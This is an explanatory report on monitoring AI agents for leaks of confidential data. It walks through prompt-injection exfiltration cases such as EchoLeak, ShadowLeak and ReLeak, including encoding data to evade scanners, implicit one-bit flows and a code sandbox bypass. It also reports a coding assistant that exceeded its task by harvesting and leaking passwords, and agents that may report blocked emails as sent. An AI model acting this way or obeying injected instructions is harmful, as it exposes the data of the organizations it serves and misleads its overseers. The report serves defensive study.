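# Monitoring AI agents' tool calls for confidential data leaving an organization

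## How does an AI agent send private data outside an organization?

An AI agent is a language model connected to software that turns the model's output into actions, such as searching a file store, reading a mailbox or sending a message. Companies give agents access to confidential material because much office work requires it. These agents can usually also connect to systems outside the company, so confidential material can leave in an email the agent sends or a web address it requests. This can happen because the agent makes a mistake or because an outsider has tricked it.

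A company that wants to stop an agent from leaking data can inspect outgoing messages for sensitive content, as data loss prevention products already do for employees. It can also label confidential data and track the labels as the data moves, which is the idea behind information flow control and its run-time form, taint tracking. Or it can examine the numbers the model computes while choosing an action and try to predict a leak from them. In each case, the best time to intervene is after the model requests an action and before any software carries it out.

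### The agent loop

The model can't send an email. It produces text, and some of that text is a structured request that names a function and its arguments. This is a tool call. Anthropic's *How tool use works*, a guide for developers, stresses that the model "never runs anything on its own": the surrounding application reads the request, runs the function and hands back the result. (Some tools, including Anthropic's web search, run on the model provider's servers instead. The company using the agent then usually sees the call only after it has run, which is too late to block it.)

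Take an assistant at a company that is preparing to buy a rival. It has four tools: `read_mail`, `search_files`, `fetch_url` and `send_mail`. A confidential file holds the price the company plans to offer, $48.50 a share. On Friday an employee asks the assistant to summarize the week's mail and send the summary to her manager. On an ordinary Friday the loop runs like this:

1. The application sends the model the employee's request, along with a description of the four tools.
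2. The model responds with a tool call: `read_mail`, with this week's dates as the argument.
3. The application fetches the messages and adds them to the conversation.
4. The application sends the whole conversation back to the model, which responds with another tool call: `send_mail`, with the manager's address and a summary.
5. The application sends the email and adds a confirmation. The model, called once more, writes a closing reply with no tool call in it, and the loop ends.

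### One sequence of tokens

The application stores the conversation as separate messages, each marked as coming from the user, the model or a tool, but the model receives them as one sequence. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes how the software joins the history into a single string every time round the loop. The software then splits the string into tokens (words or pieces of words), usually with special control tokens to mark where each message starts and stops. According to *Chat templates*, another developers' guide, from Hugging Face, every chat model works by continuing a single sequence of tokens. If the assistant has opened the bid file, that sequence contains the employee's request, the bid price and any email from a stranger.

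Any token in the sequence can affect what the model writes later. A typical language model computes a vector of numbers at each token's position in each layer, using attention to draw on earlier positions. The vector at the last position determines the next token. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* that two different prompts almost surely produce different vectors at the last position, even if they differ by only one token far back. The proof assumes randomly initialized weights and standard training. It works because some choice of weights makes the last position attend almost entirely to the spot where the prompts differ, and for these functions, if one choice of weights gives two prompts different vectors, nearly all choices do. They also ran billions of comparisons on six real models and found no two prompts that produced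 the same vector.

The theorem doesn't show that the bid price affects everything the model writes after reading it, because a different vector can still produce the same next word. But the model's architecture doesn't rule out that influence either. Engineers can trace a value through an ordinary program as the code copies it from one variable to the next, but they can't do this in a model. Costa and colleagues therefore have their system treat whatever the model writes as derived from everything in its prompt.

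The control tokens that mark who is speaking don't solve this, because they are just more tokens. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, David C explains that a programmer can pass a user's text to a database so that the engine will never execute it. A language model has no equivalent, because it only predicts the next token. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, found that models identify who is speaking largely by how the text sounds. If a passage in a web page reads like a user's request, the model's internal representation of it resembles that of a user's request, whatever tags surround it.

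### Sources, sinks and the boundary

Security engineers analyze leaks in terms of sources and sinks. For an agent, a source is a place where data enters its context (the sequence the model reads), and a sink is a tool call through which data can leave or have an effect. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) uses the same terms to explain that an attacker needs a way to influence the agent (a source) and a way to do damage (a sink). Some of the assistant's tools don't fit neatly into the category their names suggest.

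| Tool | Brings in private data | Brings in outsiders' text | Can carry data out |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| `read_mail` | yes | yes | no |
| `search_files` | yes | if outsiders can share files into the store | no |
| `fetch_url` | no | yes | yes, in the address |
| `send_mail` | no | no | yes |

`fetch_url` can send data out, which is easy to overlook because it seems only to read. Loading a page requires sending its address to a server, and the address can contain any text. OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) describes how an attacker can get the model to request an address on the attacker's own site with private text added to the end, then read the text in the server's logs. The request may be for an image that loads in the background, so the user sees nothing. Many real agents have more ways to send data out than this assistant. *Ghost in the Agent*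 (2026) catalogues tools across agent frameworks and lists code interpreters, file writers and cloud uploads among the sinks, or places data can flow to.

Whether data sent through a sink has leaked depends on who receives it. The organizational boundary separates the people and systems allowed to hold the organization's data from everyone else. It doesn't match the company's mail domain, and it can differ from file to file. An intern with a company address may not be allowed to see the bid price, while an outside adviser may be. Costa and colleagues represent the boundary as a list of permitted readers for each piece of data. If Ann, Bob and Carol may read one document and Bob, Carol and Dan may read another, only Bob and Carol may read an email that draws on both.

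The last three columns of the table are also the conditions for data theft in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025) by Willison, the programmer who coined the term "prompt injection". He argues that an attacker can easily steal data from any agent that combines access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate externally. The assistant meets all three conditions, and `read_mail` alone supplies two of them. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns these conditions into a design rule and broadens two of them, adding access to sensitive systems to the first and the ability to change anything to the third. An agent may meet two of the conditions in a session, but if it meets all three it needs a human's approval or another reliable check. A mail assistant could follow the rule by reading mail only from trusted senders, or by writing only to trusted recipients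 unless a person has approved the draft, but either restriction removes a fair amount of what people want it to do.

### An email with instructions in it

Suppose that one of the week's emails comes from a stranger. It contains plausible text about deal paperwork, along with instructions for any assistant processing the mailbox to look up the bid price and send it to an outside address. When the employee makes the same request as before, the loop runs `read_mail`, then `search_files` for the bid price, then `send_mail` to the stranger, then `send_mail` to the manager. The manager still gets a good summary. The assistant had permission to use all of these tools, and the attacker did nothing to the company's systems except send an email.

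In indirect prompt injection, instructions hidden in content the agent reads, such as an email or web page, redirect what it does. Greshake, Endres and colleagues introduced the concept in *Not what you've signed up for* (2023) and demonstrated attacks on Bing's chatbot. They also foresaw that an assistant could read an email containing instructions, gather personal data and email it out.

Injected text often doesn't look like a command. OpenAI reproduces an email that outside researchers reported in 2025, a friendly follow-up about restructuring materials with a short to-do list. The email claims that the recipient's AI assistant is fully authorized to submit an employee's name and address to a "compliance validation system". The attack worked half the time in testing.

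Newer models resist better. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) reports on a public competition in which 464 people made over 271,000 attempts against 13 models. They succeeded 8,648 times, with rates between 0.5% and 8.5% depending on the model, though they could see the agent's full conversation, which a stranger sending an email could not. On a test by the security firm Gray Swan, attackers given 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time against Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026, and 5.5% against Opus 4.8, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser based prompt injection*. That is real progress, but email is cheap. An attacker with a 0.5% chance per message who sends 200 messages has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once, if the attempts are independent. (They probably aren't quite, since a model that resists one wording will often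 resist similar ones.)

Researchers often test defenses on *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark that simulates an office suite, a Slack workspace, a travel agency and a bank. It pairs 97 user tasks with attackers' goals to make 629 test cases (949 in the later version that *Bounded Agents* (2026) uses). Fixed code then checks whether the agent did the user's task and whether the attacker achieved their goal. The attack success rates don't measure how often data leaks, because some goals, such as booking the most expensive hotel in Paris, don't involve leaking data. The standard attacks are also dated. *AutoDojo* (2026) found that they work less than 10% of the time on the model DeepSeek-v4-Pro with no defense, so a low attack success rate may be due more to the model than to the defense.

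### Lawyers, and a leak with no price in it

Suppose there is no attacker, and the employee asks the assistant to send the bid price to the company's outside lawyers. The assistant makes the same calls as in the theft: `search_files`, then `send_mail`, with $48.50 in the body and an address outside the company's domain. The two cases differ in who asked for the email and who receives it, and a monitor can't determine either from the price alone. If it blocks emails like this one, people will soon switch it off.

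An AI agent can also reveal private data through which action it takes. Suppose a stranger's email asks an assistant with access to a confidential price to open one web page if the price is above $50 and a different page if it isn't. Neither address contains the price, but whoever owns the pages learns whether it is above $50. Security researchers call this an implicit flow, whereas copying the price into an email is an explicit flow. Each choice between two pages reveals one bit. Fourteen choices are enough to find any price up to $100 to the cent, because they can distinguish 2^14, or 16,384, values and there are only 10,000 such prices. Costa and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee they prove for their own system does not rule out implicit flows.

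### Activations and probes

Software around the model can check the tool calls and the text. Whoever runs the model can also look inside it. The vectors that the model computes at each layer and token position are its activations, or hidden states. A probe is a small classifier that engineers train to read one property from them. To build one for the assistant, an engineer could record activations from many runs, some of which ended in a leak, and fit a vector of weights *w* that gives high scores to the leaking runs and low scores to the rest. For a run of *n* tokens with activations *x*₁ to *x*ₙ, the simplest version is an average:

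score = (1/*n*) · (*w*·*x*₁ + *w*·*x*₂ + … + *w*·*x*ₙ)

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), from Google, uses this as a baseline and traces linear probes to a 2016 paper by Alain and Bengio. A probe like this takes very little extra computation, because the model computes the activations anyway.

A probe learns whatever separates its training examples. If all the leaking runs happened to contain long emails, the engineer may have built a detector of long emails. Ye and colleagues faced this problem when measuring which role a model assigns to a piece of text, since user messages differ from tool results in style as well as in their tags. They wrapped identical web text in each kind of tag, so the probe could learn only from the tags. They then applied such probes to 1,000 attempts to make an agent send data out. The attacks succeeded 2% of the time where the probes measured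 the least role confusion and 70% where they measured the most. Even a well-built probe shows only that information is available in the activations. *What do your logits know?* (2026) points out that this doesn't show the model uses it.

### False alarms, misses and AUROC

A probe produces a score, and someone has to choose the threshold above which it raises an alarm. Suppose a probe scores nine tool calls from 0 to 100. Four are leaks, with scores of 90, 80, 60 and 30. Five are harmless, with scores of 70, 40, 20, 10 and 5. The false alarm rate is the share of harmless calls that trigger the alarm, and the miss rate is the share of leaks that don't trigger it.

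| Alarm above | False alarm rate | Miss rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 25 | 2 of 5 (40%) | 0 of 4 (0%) |
| 50 | 1 of 5 (20%) | 1 of 4 (25%) |
| 75 | 0 of 5 (0%) | 2 of 4 (50%) |

Many papers summarize a monitor's performance across all possible thresholds with one number, the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). The AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen leak scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless call. For example, four leaks and five harmless calls make 20 pairs, and if the leak scores higher in 17 of them, the AUROC is 0.85. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect monitor gives 1.

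A monitor with a high AUROC can still make a poor alarm. *Integrity Detection and Characterization of Malicious Injections in RAVEN II* (2026), a study of attacks on a surgical robot, explains that a few clean cases with very high scores hardly change the AUROC but determine where the threshold must go to keep the false alarm rate tolerable. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026) found the same thing with language-model agents. On one test set, a monitor that combined activations with outwardly observable signals had an AUROC of 0.957, but it caught 64% of the cases it should have caught when the threshold was set to keep false alarms within 5%, and 74% when the limit was 10%. The study had required at least 80% at both settings.

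Even a 5% false alarm rate produces many false alarms when nearly everything an agent does is harmless. *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (2026) reports detection at false alarm rates as low as 1% for this reason. If a company's agents made 10,000 tool calls a day and 10 of them were leaks, a monitor with a 5% false alarm rate and a 36% miss rate would raise about 500 false alarms and catch about six of the leaks. About one alarm in 80 would be a real leak.

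## What do the known leaks have in common?

Willison listed 17 cases between April 2023 and June 2025 in which researchers got private data out of AI assistants, in products from OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Slack and others. In the best-documented attacks, an outsider's text reached an agent that could also read private data, and the data left by a route that didn't look like sending data, such as the address of an image or a proposed change to a public software project.

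### Images in the answer

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers employees' questions by searching their mail, files and chats. In June 2025, researchers at Aim Security disclosed EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711), a flaw that let an outsider steal that material by sending one email. *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* (Ravia, 2025) is the discoverers' account.

The attack begins when an employee who has received the email asks Copilot an ordinary question. Copilot searches for relevant material and pulls the email into its context. The researchers repeated their instructions under many headings, such as onboarding and leave, so that many questions would bring up the email. The instructions direct Copilot to take the most sensitive information in its context and put it in the address of an image in its answer. The employee's browser loads the image automatically, and the request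 carries the information to the attacker's server. Researchers call this a zero-click attack because the employee doesn't have to click on anything.

Microsoft had several safeguards in place, and the researchers got past all of them:

- A classifier screened incoming text for injected instructions. The email addressed its human recipient and never mentioned AI, so the classifier let it through.
- A filter removed outside links from Copilot's answers. However, Markdown, the notation Copilot uses to format text, also lets a writer put a link's address at the end, like a footnote. The filter missed links and images in that form.
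- The browser would load images only from a list of approved sites. That list included a Microsoft Teams service that would fetch any address it received, so the browser contacted Teams and Teams contacted the attacker.
- Copilot normally cites the material it uses. The email asked its reader not to mention it, and Copilot left it out.

These safeguards checked wording, link formats and site names, but not whether an outsider's text had caused private data to end up in a web address. Ravia calls such a leak an "LLM scope violation" and compares it to a program with few permissions using a more privileged program to read files on its behalf.

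Aim reported the flaw in January 2025, and Microsoft finished fixing it on its own servers in May. According to *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025), Microsoft now strips footnote-style links and embedded images from incoming outside content. It also reportedly lets companies stop Copilot from using outside messages in some contexts. Reddy and Gujral suggest also wrapping outside text in tags and telling the model never to follow instructions inside them. That might help a little, but Ye and colleagues found that models identify the speaker largely by how the text sounds, which is a reason not to rely on it. Microsoft said nobody had exploited the flaw in the wild, according to SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration*.

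Copilot had no tool for sending email in this attack. The model only searched for material and wrote an answer, and the browser sent the data out when it displayed that answer. A monitor that checked only tool calls would have missed the leak. Data can also leave through the final reply if the software that displays it loads images or follows links.

ForcedLeak sent data out in a similar way from Agentforce, a set of agents that work with the customer records a company keeps in Salesforce. The attacker didn't need an employee's email address, because many companies have a contact form on their website that creates a sales lead in Salesforce. Researchers at the security firm Noma put their instructions in this form. When an employee asked Agentforce to process the lead, it collected customer data and put it in the address of an image.

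Salesforce also had a list of trusted sites, but one domain on it had expired. SecurityWeek explained that anyone could have registered it and used it to receive the data. Noma said in a statement quoted by Salesforce Ben, a news site for Salesforce users, that an expired domain "retains its trusted status while being under malicious control". Noma demonstrated the theft with its own server. Salesforce took back the domain and, according to The Hacker News (2025), began blocking its agents from sending output to addresses outside an enforced list. ThaiCERT's *ForcedLeak Vulnerability in Salesforce Agentforce Risks CRM Data Exposure via Prompt Injection* dates Noma's report to July 28, 2025 and the fix to September 8.

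### Web pages and public code

ChatGPT's Deep Research agent reads sources for up to half an hour and then writes a report. It can open web pages, and users can connect it to their Gmail accounts. Radware's *ShadowLeak* describes how the security company used an email to make the agent find an employee's name and address in the inbox and open a URL containing them. The friendly message about restructuring materials that OpenAI later reproduced came from this research.

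Radware's early attempts failed. The agent refused plain requests and searched online for the unfamiliar address instead of opening it. The researchers got further by naming the browsing tool and telling the agent to keep trying, but it sometimes opened the address without the personal details. It included them reliably once the email contained an instruction to encode them first, supposedly for security. Radware thinks this worked because the software that opened the page received only a harmless-looking string of characters. That is plausible, though Radware couldn't inspect the software. The final version worked every time in Radware's tests, while OpenAI put the success rate at half.

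The agent opened the page from OpenAI's servers, so the request never passed through the employee's computer or the company's network. The company's web gateway and browser policies therefore couldn't block or record it. OpenAI restricted the image addresses that ChatGPT could display, but Radware found no comparable restriction on the pages the agent could open. Radware reported the flaw on June 18, 2025. OpenAI fixed it in early August without telling Radware, then acknowledged it on September 3.

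In another case, an agent copied private data to a public page on the same website. GitHub hosts software projects in public and private repositories, and developers can connect agents to it through a server that uses the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way of offering tools to models. Anyone can file an issue, such as a bug report, on a public repository. For Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025), researchers filed an issue containing instructions and then, as the account's owner, asked Claude 4 Opus to look at the open issues. The agent read the owner's private repositories and copied what it found into a pull request (a proposed change to the code) on the public one. Anyone could then read the owner's salary and plans to move to South America. Invariant had set up the repositories for the demonstration, so there was no real victim.

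A list of trusted sites wouldn't have stopped the leak, because the agent needed GitHub to do its job and the data left the organization by moving between two repositories in the same account. Claude's desktop app asks the user to approve each tool call by default, so an attentive user might have noticed the pull request. But Invariant says many users choose "always allow" and stop watching.

Invariant argues that GitHub can't solve the problem by changing its server, because the server's code works as intended. This seems slightly too strong. The server handles both the read from the private repository and the write to the public one, so it could in principle refuse the write after the read. But it couldn't stop the agent from sending the same data through another company's tool. Invariant's remedy is a rule in the agent's software that limits each session to one repository, which is cruder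 than labelling the private data and tracking the labels.

GitHub (2025) announced in August that its MCP server would scan tool calls involving public repositories for secrets such as passwords and access tokens. The scan would stop an agent from posting a recognizable password, but it wouldn't have stopped the leak in the demonstration, because the scan looks for secrets of that kind and a salary doesn't resemble one.

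### New features, new exits

Vendors promptly fixed almost all the flaws on Willison's list, usually by closing the route through which data leaked. But an attacker may still be able to redirect the model, and each new feature may create another route for data to leave.

Copilot is the clearest example. In June 2026, *SearchLeak* (Taler, 2026) described how researchers at the security company Varonis stole emails, login codes and files through Copilot's enterprise search after the victim clicked once. In August, Varonis disclosed CoSnitch, another chain of flaws, which let attackers use malicious links and plant false entries in Copilot's long-term memory, according to TechRadar's *Experts manage to hack Microsoft Copilot by continually asking it questions*. Microsoft patched both.

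Then on December 3, 2026 the team that had found EchoLeak, by now part of Cato Networks, disclosed three more zero-click attacks on Copilot. Simonovich (2026), in *ReLeak*, presented them, and Faisal (2026), in *An Unread Email Could Turn Microsoft 365 Copilot Into a Data Thief*, describes the routes. All three start with an email that the victim never has to open:

- Copilot puts confidential data in an image address, and Microsoft's Bing service fetches the image from the attacker's server. Bing was already among the approved image sources that Ravia listed in 2025.
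- Copilot saves a document that contains a link with confidential data in it. Microsoft's background software later processes the document, and the data leaves.
- Copilot runs Python code in a sandbox (an isolated environment) that is supposed to have no network access. The researchers got around the restriction and sent data directly to an outside server.

The document attack would be especially easy for a tool-call monitor to miss, because saving a file internally looks harmless and no data has left the company when the call finishes. To catch the attack, the monitor would have to inspect the file for outside links or follow the data into the background software.

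Microsoft's injection defenses blocked none of the three attacks. The company patched the code sandbox in September and the other two routes in November, and Cato says it knows of no affected customers.

Agentforce has had a similar history. A year after ForcedLeak, Poireault (2026), in *Vulnerabilities in Salesforce Agentforce Expose Wider AI Agent Risk*, reported on SalesBleed, a set of weaknesses that could let customer records leave in DNS lookups, which computers use to turn a site's name into a numerical address. A lookup normally reaches a server chosen by the domain's owner, so an attacker who owns a domain can receive data written into the name being looked up, even if no web page loads. Administrators' settings can also have gaps. PromptArmor's *Atlassian Rovo Exfiltrates Data, Bypassing Controls* shows Jira tickets and Confluence documents in an attacker's logs, despite organization-level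 controls on the agent's web searches.

### A leak with no attacker

*'I leaked secrets'* (Udinmwen, November 2026) reports on an AI coding assistant that couldn't find a configuration file during a routine code review. It instead gathered all of the computer's environment variables (settings that programs read, where developers often keep passwords) and leaked live passwords. By the assistant's own account, it leaked production passwords and HR access tokens after reading entire configuration files in ten sessions. This account is weaker evidence than a log, since models can be wrong about what they did, but the behavior is plausible because reading every available setting is a quick way to get past a missing file.

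An agent can expose a password like this without calling any tool that sends messages. If another company runs the model, that company receives everything the agent reads. Whether this is a leak depends on whether the organization allows the provider to have that data. Many companies allow a provider to process their source code but would not want it to have their production passwords.

A perfect detector of injected instructions would have raised no alarm during the code review, because there were no injected instructions. It would also raise alarms when nothing leaks, since agents usually ignore injected instructions, as the public competition showed. Injection detectors may still warn of a theft before it happens, but a company can't use their accuracy to estimate how many leaks they will catch.

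Some attacks involve no injected text. *AI agent security* (Constantin, July 2026) reported that Manifold Security had found a way for another browser extension to control Anthropic's Claude for Chrome. Claude's extension waits for the user to click before it runs any of nine built-in tasks, but it didn't check that the click was real. Another extension could fake a click and make Claude read the user's Gmail, documents and calendar. Anthropic wrote the instructions for those tasks, so scanning emails and web pages for suspicious instructions wouldn't reveal the attack.

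Accidental leaks may be easier to catch than attacks. An agent that exposes a password by mistake has no reason to disguise it, so a scanner that recognizes passwords has a good chance of finding it. The ShadowLeak email contained instructions for the agent to encode the data, and an attacker who knows about a scanner can keep trying encodings until one gets past it.

### How often do criminals do this?

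The attacks described here are all researchers' demonstrations, and nobody has published a good estimate of how often criminals steal data this way. *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) reported in August that criminals were developing tools to target AI agents. The report is evidence of criminals' interest, but a company can't use it to estimate how likely an attack is or how often attacks succeed.

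The lack of known victims is only mildly reassuring, because victims might not notice. With EchoLeak, an employee would have seen at most what looked like a broken image. ShadowLeak left no trace on the screen or in the company's network logs. Microsoft's statement that nobody exploited EchoLeak is stronger evidence, because the stolen data would have passed through its own Teams service. However, Microsoft also has an interest in reassuring customers.

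The researchers have an interest in making the flaws look serious. Aim, Invariant and Radware all promote products for securing agents in the same posts that announce their findings. The flaws were real, and Microsoft, OpenAI and Salesforce changed their systems in response. But a demonstration shows only that an attack can work under conditions the researchers chose, not that criminals are using it.

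### Where a check could have stopped the data

Each of these leaks passed through at least one point where software could have stopped it, but the company that owned the data often didn't control that point. Ravia writes that, as far as Aim knew, no administrator's setting could have prevented EchoLeak, and only OpenAI could have inspected ShadowLeak's web request before it went out. But in the GitHub case, the user's own software could have checked the pull request.

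| Case | Private source | Sink | Where a check could have stopped the transfer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EchoLeak | Microsoft 365 mail, files and chats | Image address, relayed by Teams | After the model wrote its answer, before the browser displayed it |
| ForcedLeak | Salesforce customer records | Image address on an expired trusted domain | Before any software loaded the image |
| ShadowLeak | Gmail inbox | Web request from OpenAI's servers | Before the browsing tool opened the address |
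| GitHub MCP | Private repositories | Pull request on a public repository | Before the agent created the pull request |
| ReLeak, images | Data available to Copilot | Image address, fetched by Bing | Before the browser displayed the answer |
| ReLeak, documents | Data available to Copilot | Link in a saved document | Before Copilot saved the file, or before background software processed it |
| ReLeak, code | Data available to Copilot | Network connection from the code sandbox | Before the code ran, or at the sandbox's network boundary |
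| SalesBleed | Salesforce customer records | DNS lookup | Before the lookup left Salesforce's systems |
| Coding assistant | Computer variables and configuration files | Wherever the session's text went | Before the passwords entered the model's context |

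## What can data loss prevention catch when an agent is the sender?

Data loss prevention (DLP) products inspect data in use, in motion or in storage, and block or log transfers that break a company's rules. DLP works well on data with a recognizable form, such as card numbers, but badly on a single fact that an agent can put into its own words. Microsoft and Google now offer DLP rules for AI assistants, but most of these control what the assistant reads, not what it sends.

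### Labels and inspection points

A DLP product first scans mailboxes and file stores to find sensitive data. Either the product or an employee then attaches a sensitivity label, such as "Confidential", to each sensitive file. The label stays with the file and can encrypt it or add a footer. Other rules can then check for the label without analyzing the whole file again.

A rule that looks for labels will ignore every file that doesn't have one yet, and labeling a large archive takes time. Microsoft Purview, a suite of data security products, can automatically label 500,000 stored files a day for each customer, according to Information security and compliance's *Things to Know About Microsoft Purview* (2026), a specialist's blog post. At that rate, 20 million files would take 40 days. Microsoft plans to let companies keep unlabeled sensitive files out of answers from Cowork, its assistant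 for long tasks, but Windows Forum's *Microsoft Purview Plans to Exclude Unlabeled Sensitive Files and Emails* (2026) gives an estimated date of January 2027.

DLP products inspect data in three places:

- On the device, software can see what an employee pastes, uploads or copies. Purview can stop someone from pasting card numbers into ChatGPT, and it now also monitors file transfers over FTP and SFTP on Windows computers.
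- On the network, a gateway inspects traffic on its way out of the company.
- In cloud services, the mail or file service checks each message or shared file itself.

### Four kinds of detector

The simplest detectors look for patterns, such as 16 digits in a row, and then apply a checksum to rule out coincidences. Payment cards use the Luhn checksum. Starting from the right, the software doubles every second digit, subtracts 9 from any result above 9, and adds up all the digits. A valid number's total is divisible by 10. For example, developers use the number 5500 0000 0000 0004 for testing. The first 5 doubles to 10, which becomes 1. The second 5 and the final 4 don't change, and the zeros add nothing, so the total is 10 and the number passes. If the last digit were 5, the total would be 11 and the number would fail.

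One in ten random 16-digit numbers passes this test, so a log of 1,000 random order numbers of that length would produce about 100 false matches. To reduce these, products often also check the opening digits or look for nearby words such as "expires".

Exact matching avoids most of these coincidences by looking for a company's actual records. The company supplies a table of, for example, customers' names and account numbers, and the product stores a hash of each entry. A hash is a fixed-length string computed from a piece of text. The same text always gives the same hash, but changing one character gives a completely different one. The product hashes the words and numbers in an outgoing message and compares the results with the stored hashes. This works well for account numbers but less well for a price, since a lunch receipt can also come to $48.50. To reduce such false matches, the rule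 could require the target company's name to appear nearby.

Document fingerprinting detects passages from a particular file. In one common method, the software hashes every run of five consecutive words in the file and counts how many of those hashes appear in the outgoing text. Suppose the bid file contains the sentence "The board approved an offer of $48.50 a share for all outstanding stock", which has 13 words and therefore nine runs of five. An email containing "Directors agreed to pay $48.50 a share for all outstanding stock" matches three of those runs. An email containing only "$48.50" matches none.

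Trained classifiers are models that learn from examples to recognize a kind of document, such as a contract or a merger plan. They can recognize a subject even when the wording is new. According to Google (2026), administrators previously had to label training files by hand before AI could classify files in Google Drive. A version that uses Google's Gemini models to apply the labels entered open beta in August.

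### Sending the bid price

Suppose the assistant from the takeover example emails the bid price to a stranger. The table shows what each detector would probably do, based on how the methods work rather than on product tests.

| Price in the email | Pattern | Exact match | Fingerprint of the bid file | Trained classifier |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Copied: "$48.50" | Matches, as do all other prices | Matches if the price is in the table | Misses the price alone, but matches a long copied passage | May match if the email discusses a takeover |
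| Paraphrased: "fifty cents under forty-nine dollars" | Misses | Misses | Misses | May match if the email discusses a takeover |
| Translated into French: "48,50 dollars" | Matches if the pattern allows a decimal comma | Misses unless the product standardizes numbers first | Misses | May match if it works in French |
| Split: "48" in one email, "50" in the next | Misses | Misses | Misses | Probably misses |

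Of the four methods, the classifier handles rewording best, but it detects a message's topic rather than whether the message contains confidential information. An email about newspaper speculation on the same takeover could score just as high, while a number with no context might score close to zero. Encoding the price, as the ShadowLeak email instructed its agent to do with personal data, would defeat all four methods unless the product decoded the text before inspecting it.

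These detectors inspect the form of the content, whereas taint tracking follows its origin. A taint tracker would mark the price when the assistant opened the bid file, then mark anything the assistant computed from it. The paraphrase, the translation and both halves of the split price would all carry the mark, so the tracker wouldn't need to recognize them. But if it marked everything the model wrote after opening the file, it would also block a harmless email about lunch.

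Content inspection has an advantage when the data's origin is unknown. If a customer types a card number into an ordinary support message, a pattern can find it even though nobody marked the message as a sensitive source. Both methods still need a rule about recipients to let the email to the company's lawyers through.

### Warnings without a person to warn

When a detector finds a match, the product can log the transfer, warn the sender, block the message, encrypt it so that only approved recipients can open it, or ask the sender for a reason before letting it through. Companies often start with logging because a bad blocking rule interrupts work.

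Warnings and requests for a reason are designed for human senders. A person who has attached the wrong spreadsheet may notice the mistake when a warning appears. An agent could probably give a convincing reason for sending almost anything, particularly if a prompt injection in an email supplied one.

Blocking doesn't require a person to step in, but the agent can continue as if its action had succeeded. In its documentation for Agent 365, a system for running and managing companies' agents, Microsoft warns that an agent "is unaware of the block action". The agent might, for example, report that it had sent an email that was blocked. Its owner therefore has to monitor the policy and work out how a block affects later steps.

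### Permissions, servers and lost labels

Many assistants act with the permissions of the person using them. Bertram (2026), in *Stop Copilot Summarizing Confidential Files with Purview DLP*, describes an analyst who can open a library of board papers because someone added a project group three years ago. The analyst may never have looked there, but Copilot can summarize the papers when asked about the latest quarter. A DLP rule can keep the papers out of Copilot's answer, but the analyst can still open them. Office365ITPros' *DLP Prevents Microsoft 365 Copilot from Processing External Email* (2026) points out that an injection attack on an executive's Copilot could be especially serious because Copilot has the executive's permissions.

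Agents in Agent 365, by contrast, have their own identities, and someone has to share files with them explicitly. This is safer as long as people don't share whole libraries for convenience.

When an agent sends data from its vendor's servers, as in the ShadowLeak attack, companies depend on the vendor's controls. Microsoft's *Map Purview capabilities to agent types* lists full information protection for Microsoft 365 Copilot agents, but only data classification and insider-risk monitoring for ChatGPT Enterprise agents. It lists none of these for Claude Enterprise agents and recommends network-level controls or another Microsoft product instead. A network control could stop employees from reaching Claude, but it couldn't inspect requests Claude makes from Anthropic's servers.

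Agents on employees' own computers present a different problem. Software on the device can in principle monitor what they do, but it may not support them yet. *Microsoft Purview Ignite 2026* (Information security and compliance, 2026) advises companies to treat local agents as a new route for data to leave. Microsoft announced DLP for them in November, but most of the features it announced that month don't enter public preview until January 2027.

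Agents can also separate data from its label. When a person forwards a labeled file, the label goes with it. When an agent reads the file and writes a summary, the summary is new text, and it has a label only if the software adds one. Microsoft's *Manage Sensitivity Labels for Agent Embedded File Content* warns that agents can become a "label-stripping mechanism" if companies don't configure this properly. Microsoft's own products differ:

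- In Agent 365, new content doesn't inherit labels from its sources, so a summary of the bid file would start with no automatic label or encryption.
- Cowork does pass labels on to new Word, PowerPoint and Outlook content. If it draws on several sources, Microsoft says, the new document gets the label with the highest priority. A user can still replace that label.
- Copilot doesn't recognize the labels that protect Teams chats, according to Microsoft. If the deal team discussed the price in a chat, a document based on that chat wouldn't inherit the label.

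Cowork's label inheritance is a simple kind of origin tracking. A paraphrase of the bid price would get the same label as a copy, because the label depends on the source file, not its wording. But a single ranking of labels can't represent every restriction. Suppose Cowork writes a memo using one file that only the deal team may open and another that only the personnel department may open. If the deal team's label ranks higher, the memo gets that label, and the deal team can read the personnel department's material. Costa and colleagues use lists of permitted readers, which would avoid this.

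### What the Copilot and Gemini rules cover

Purview lets a company stop Copilot from using files and emails with particular labels. It can also make Copilot refuse a prompt that contains sensitive data, such as a passport number, or answer the prompt without searching the web. These rules now cover Cowork too.

Google's rules for Gemini check what the user types, the sources the user links to and the Workspace data that Gemini finds. They can look for labels, predefined types of data, particular words and custom patterns. When a rule finds a match, it can either block Gemini from using the source or log the event and let Gemini continue.

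Keeping a file out of the model's context protects it better than inspecting what the model writes. If the bid price never enters the context, the assistant can't paraphrase, translate or split it. But the assistant also can't send the price to the lawyers when an employee asks, and the protection fails if the same price appears in an unlabeled email.

Both companies document gaps in their rules. Microsoft lists several for Copilot:

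- DLP doesn't scan files that a user uploads directly into a prompt. This was still true on December 1, 2026, though Microsoft had announced a preview that would scan them.
- The rule for labeled items doesn't cover calendar invites or emails sent before 2025, and it covers stored files only in SharePoint Online and OneDrive for Business.
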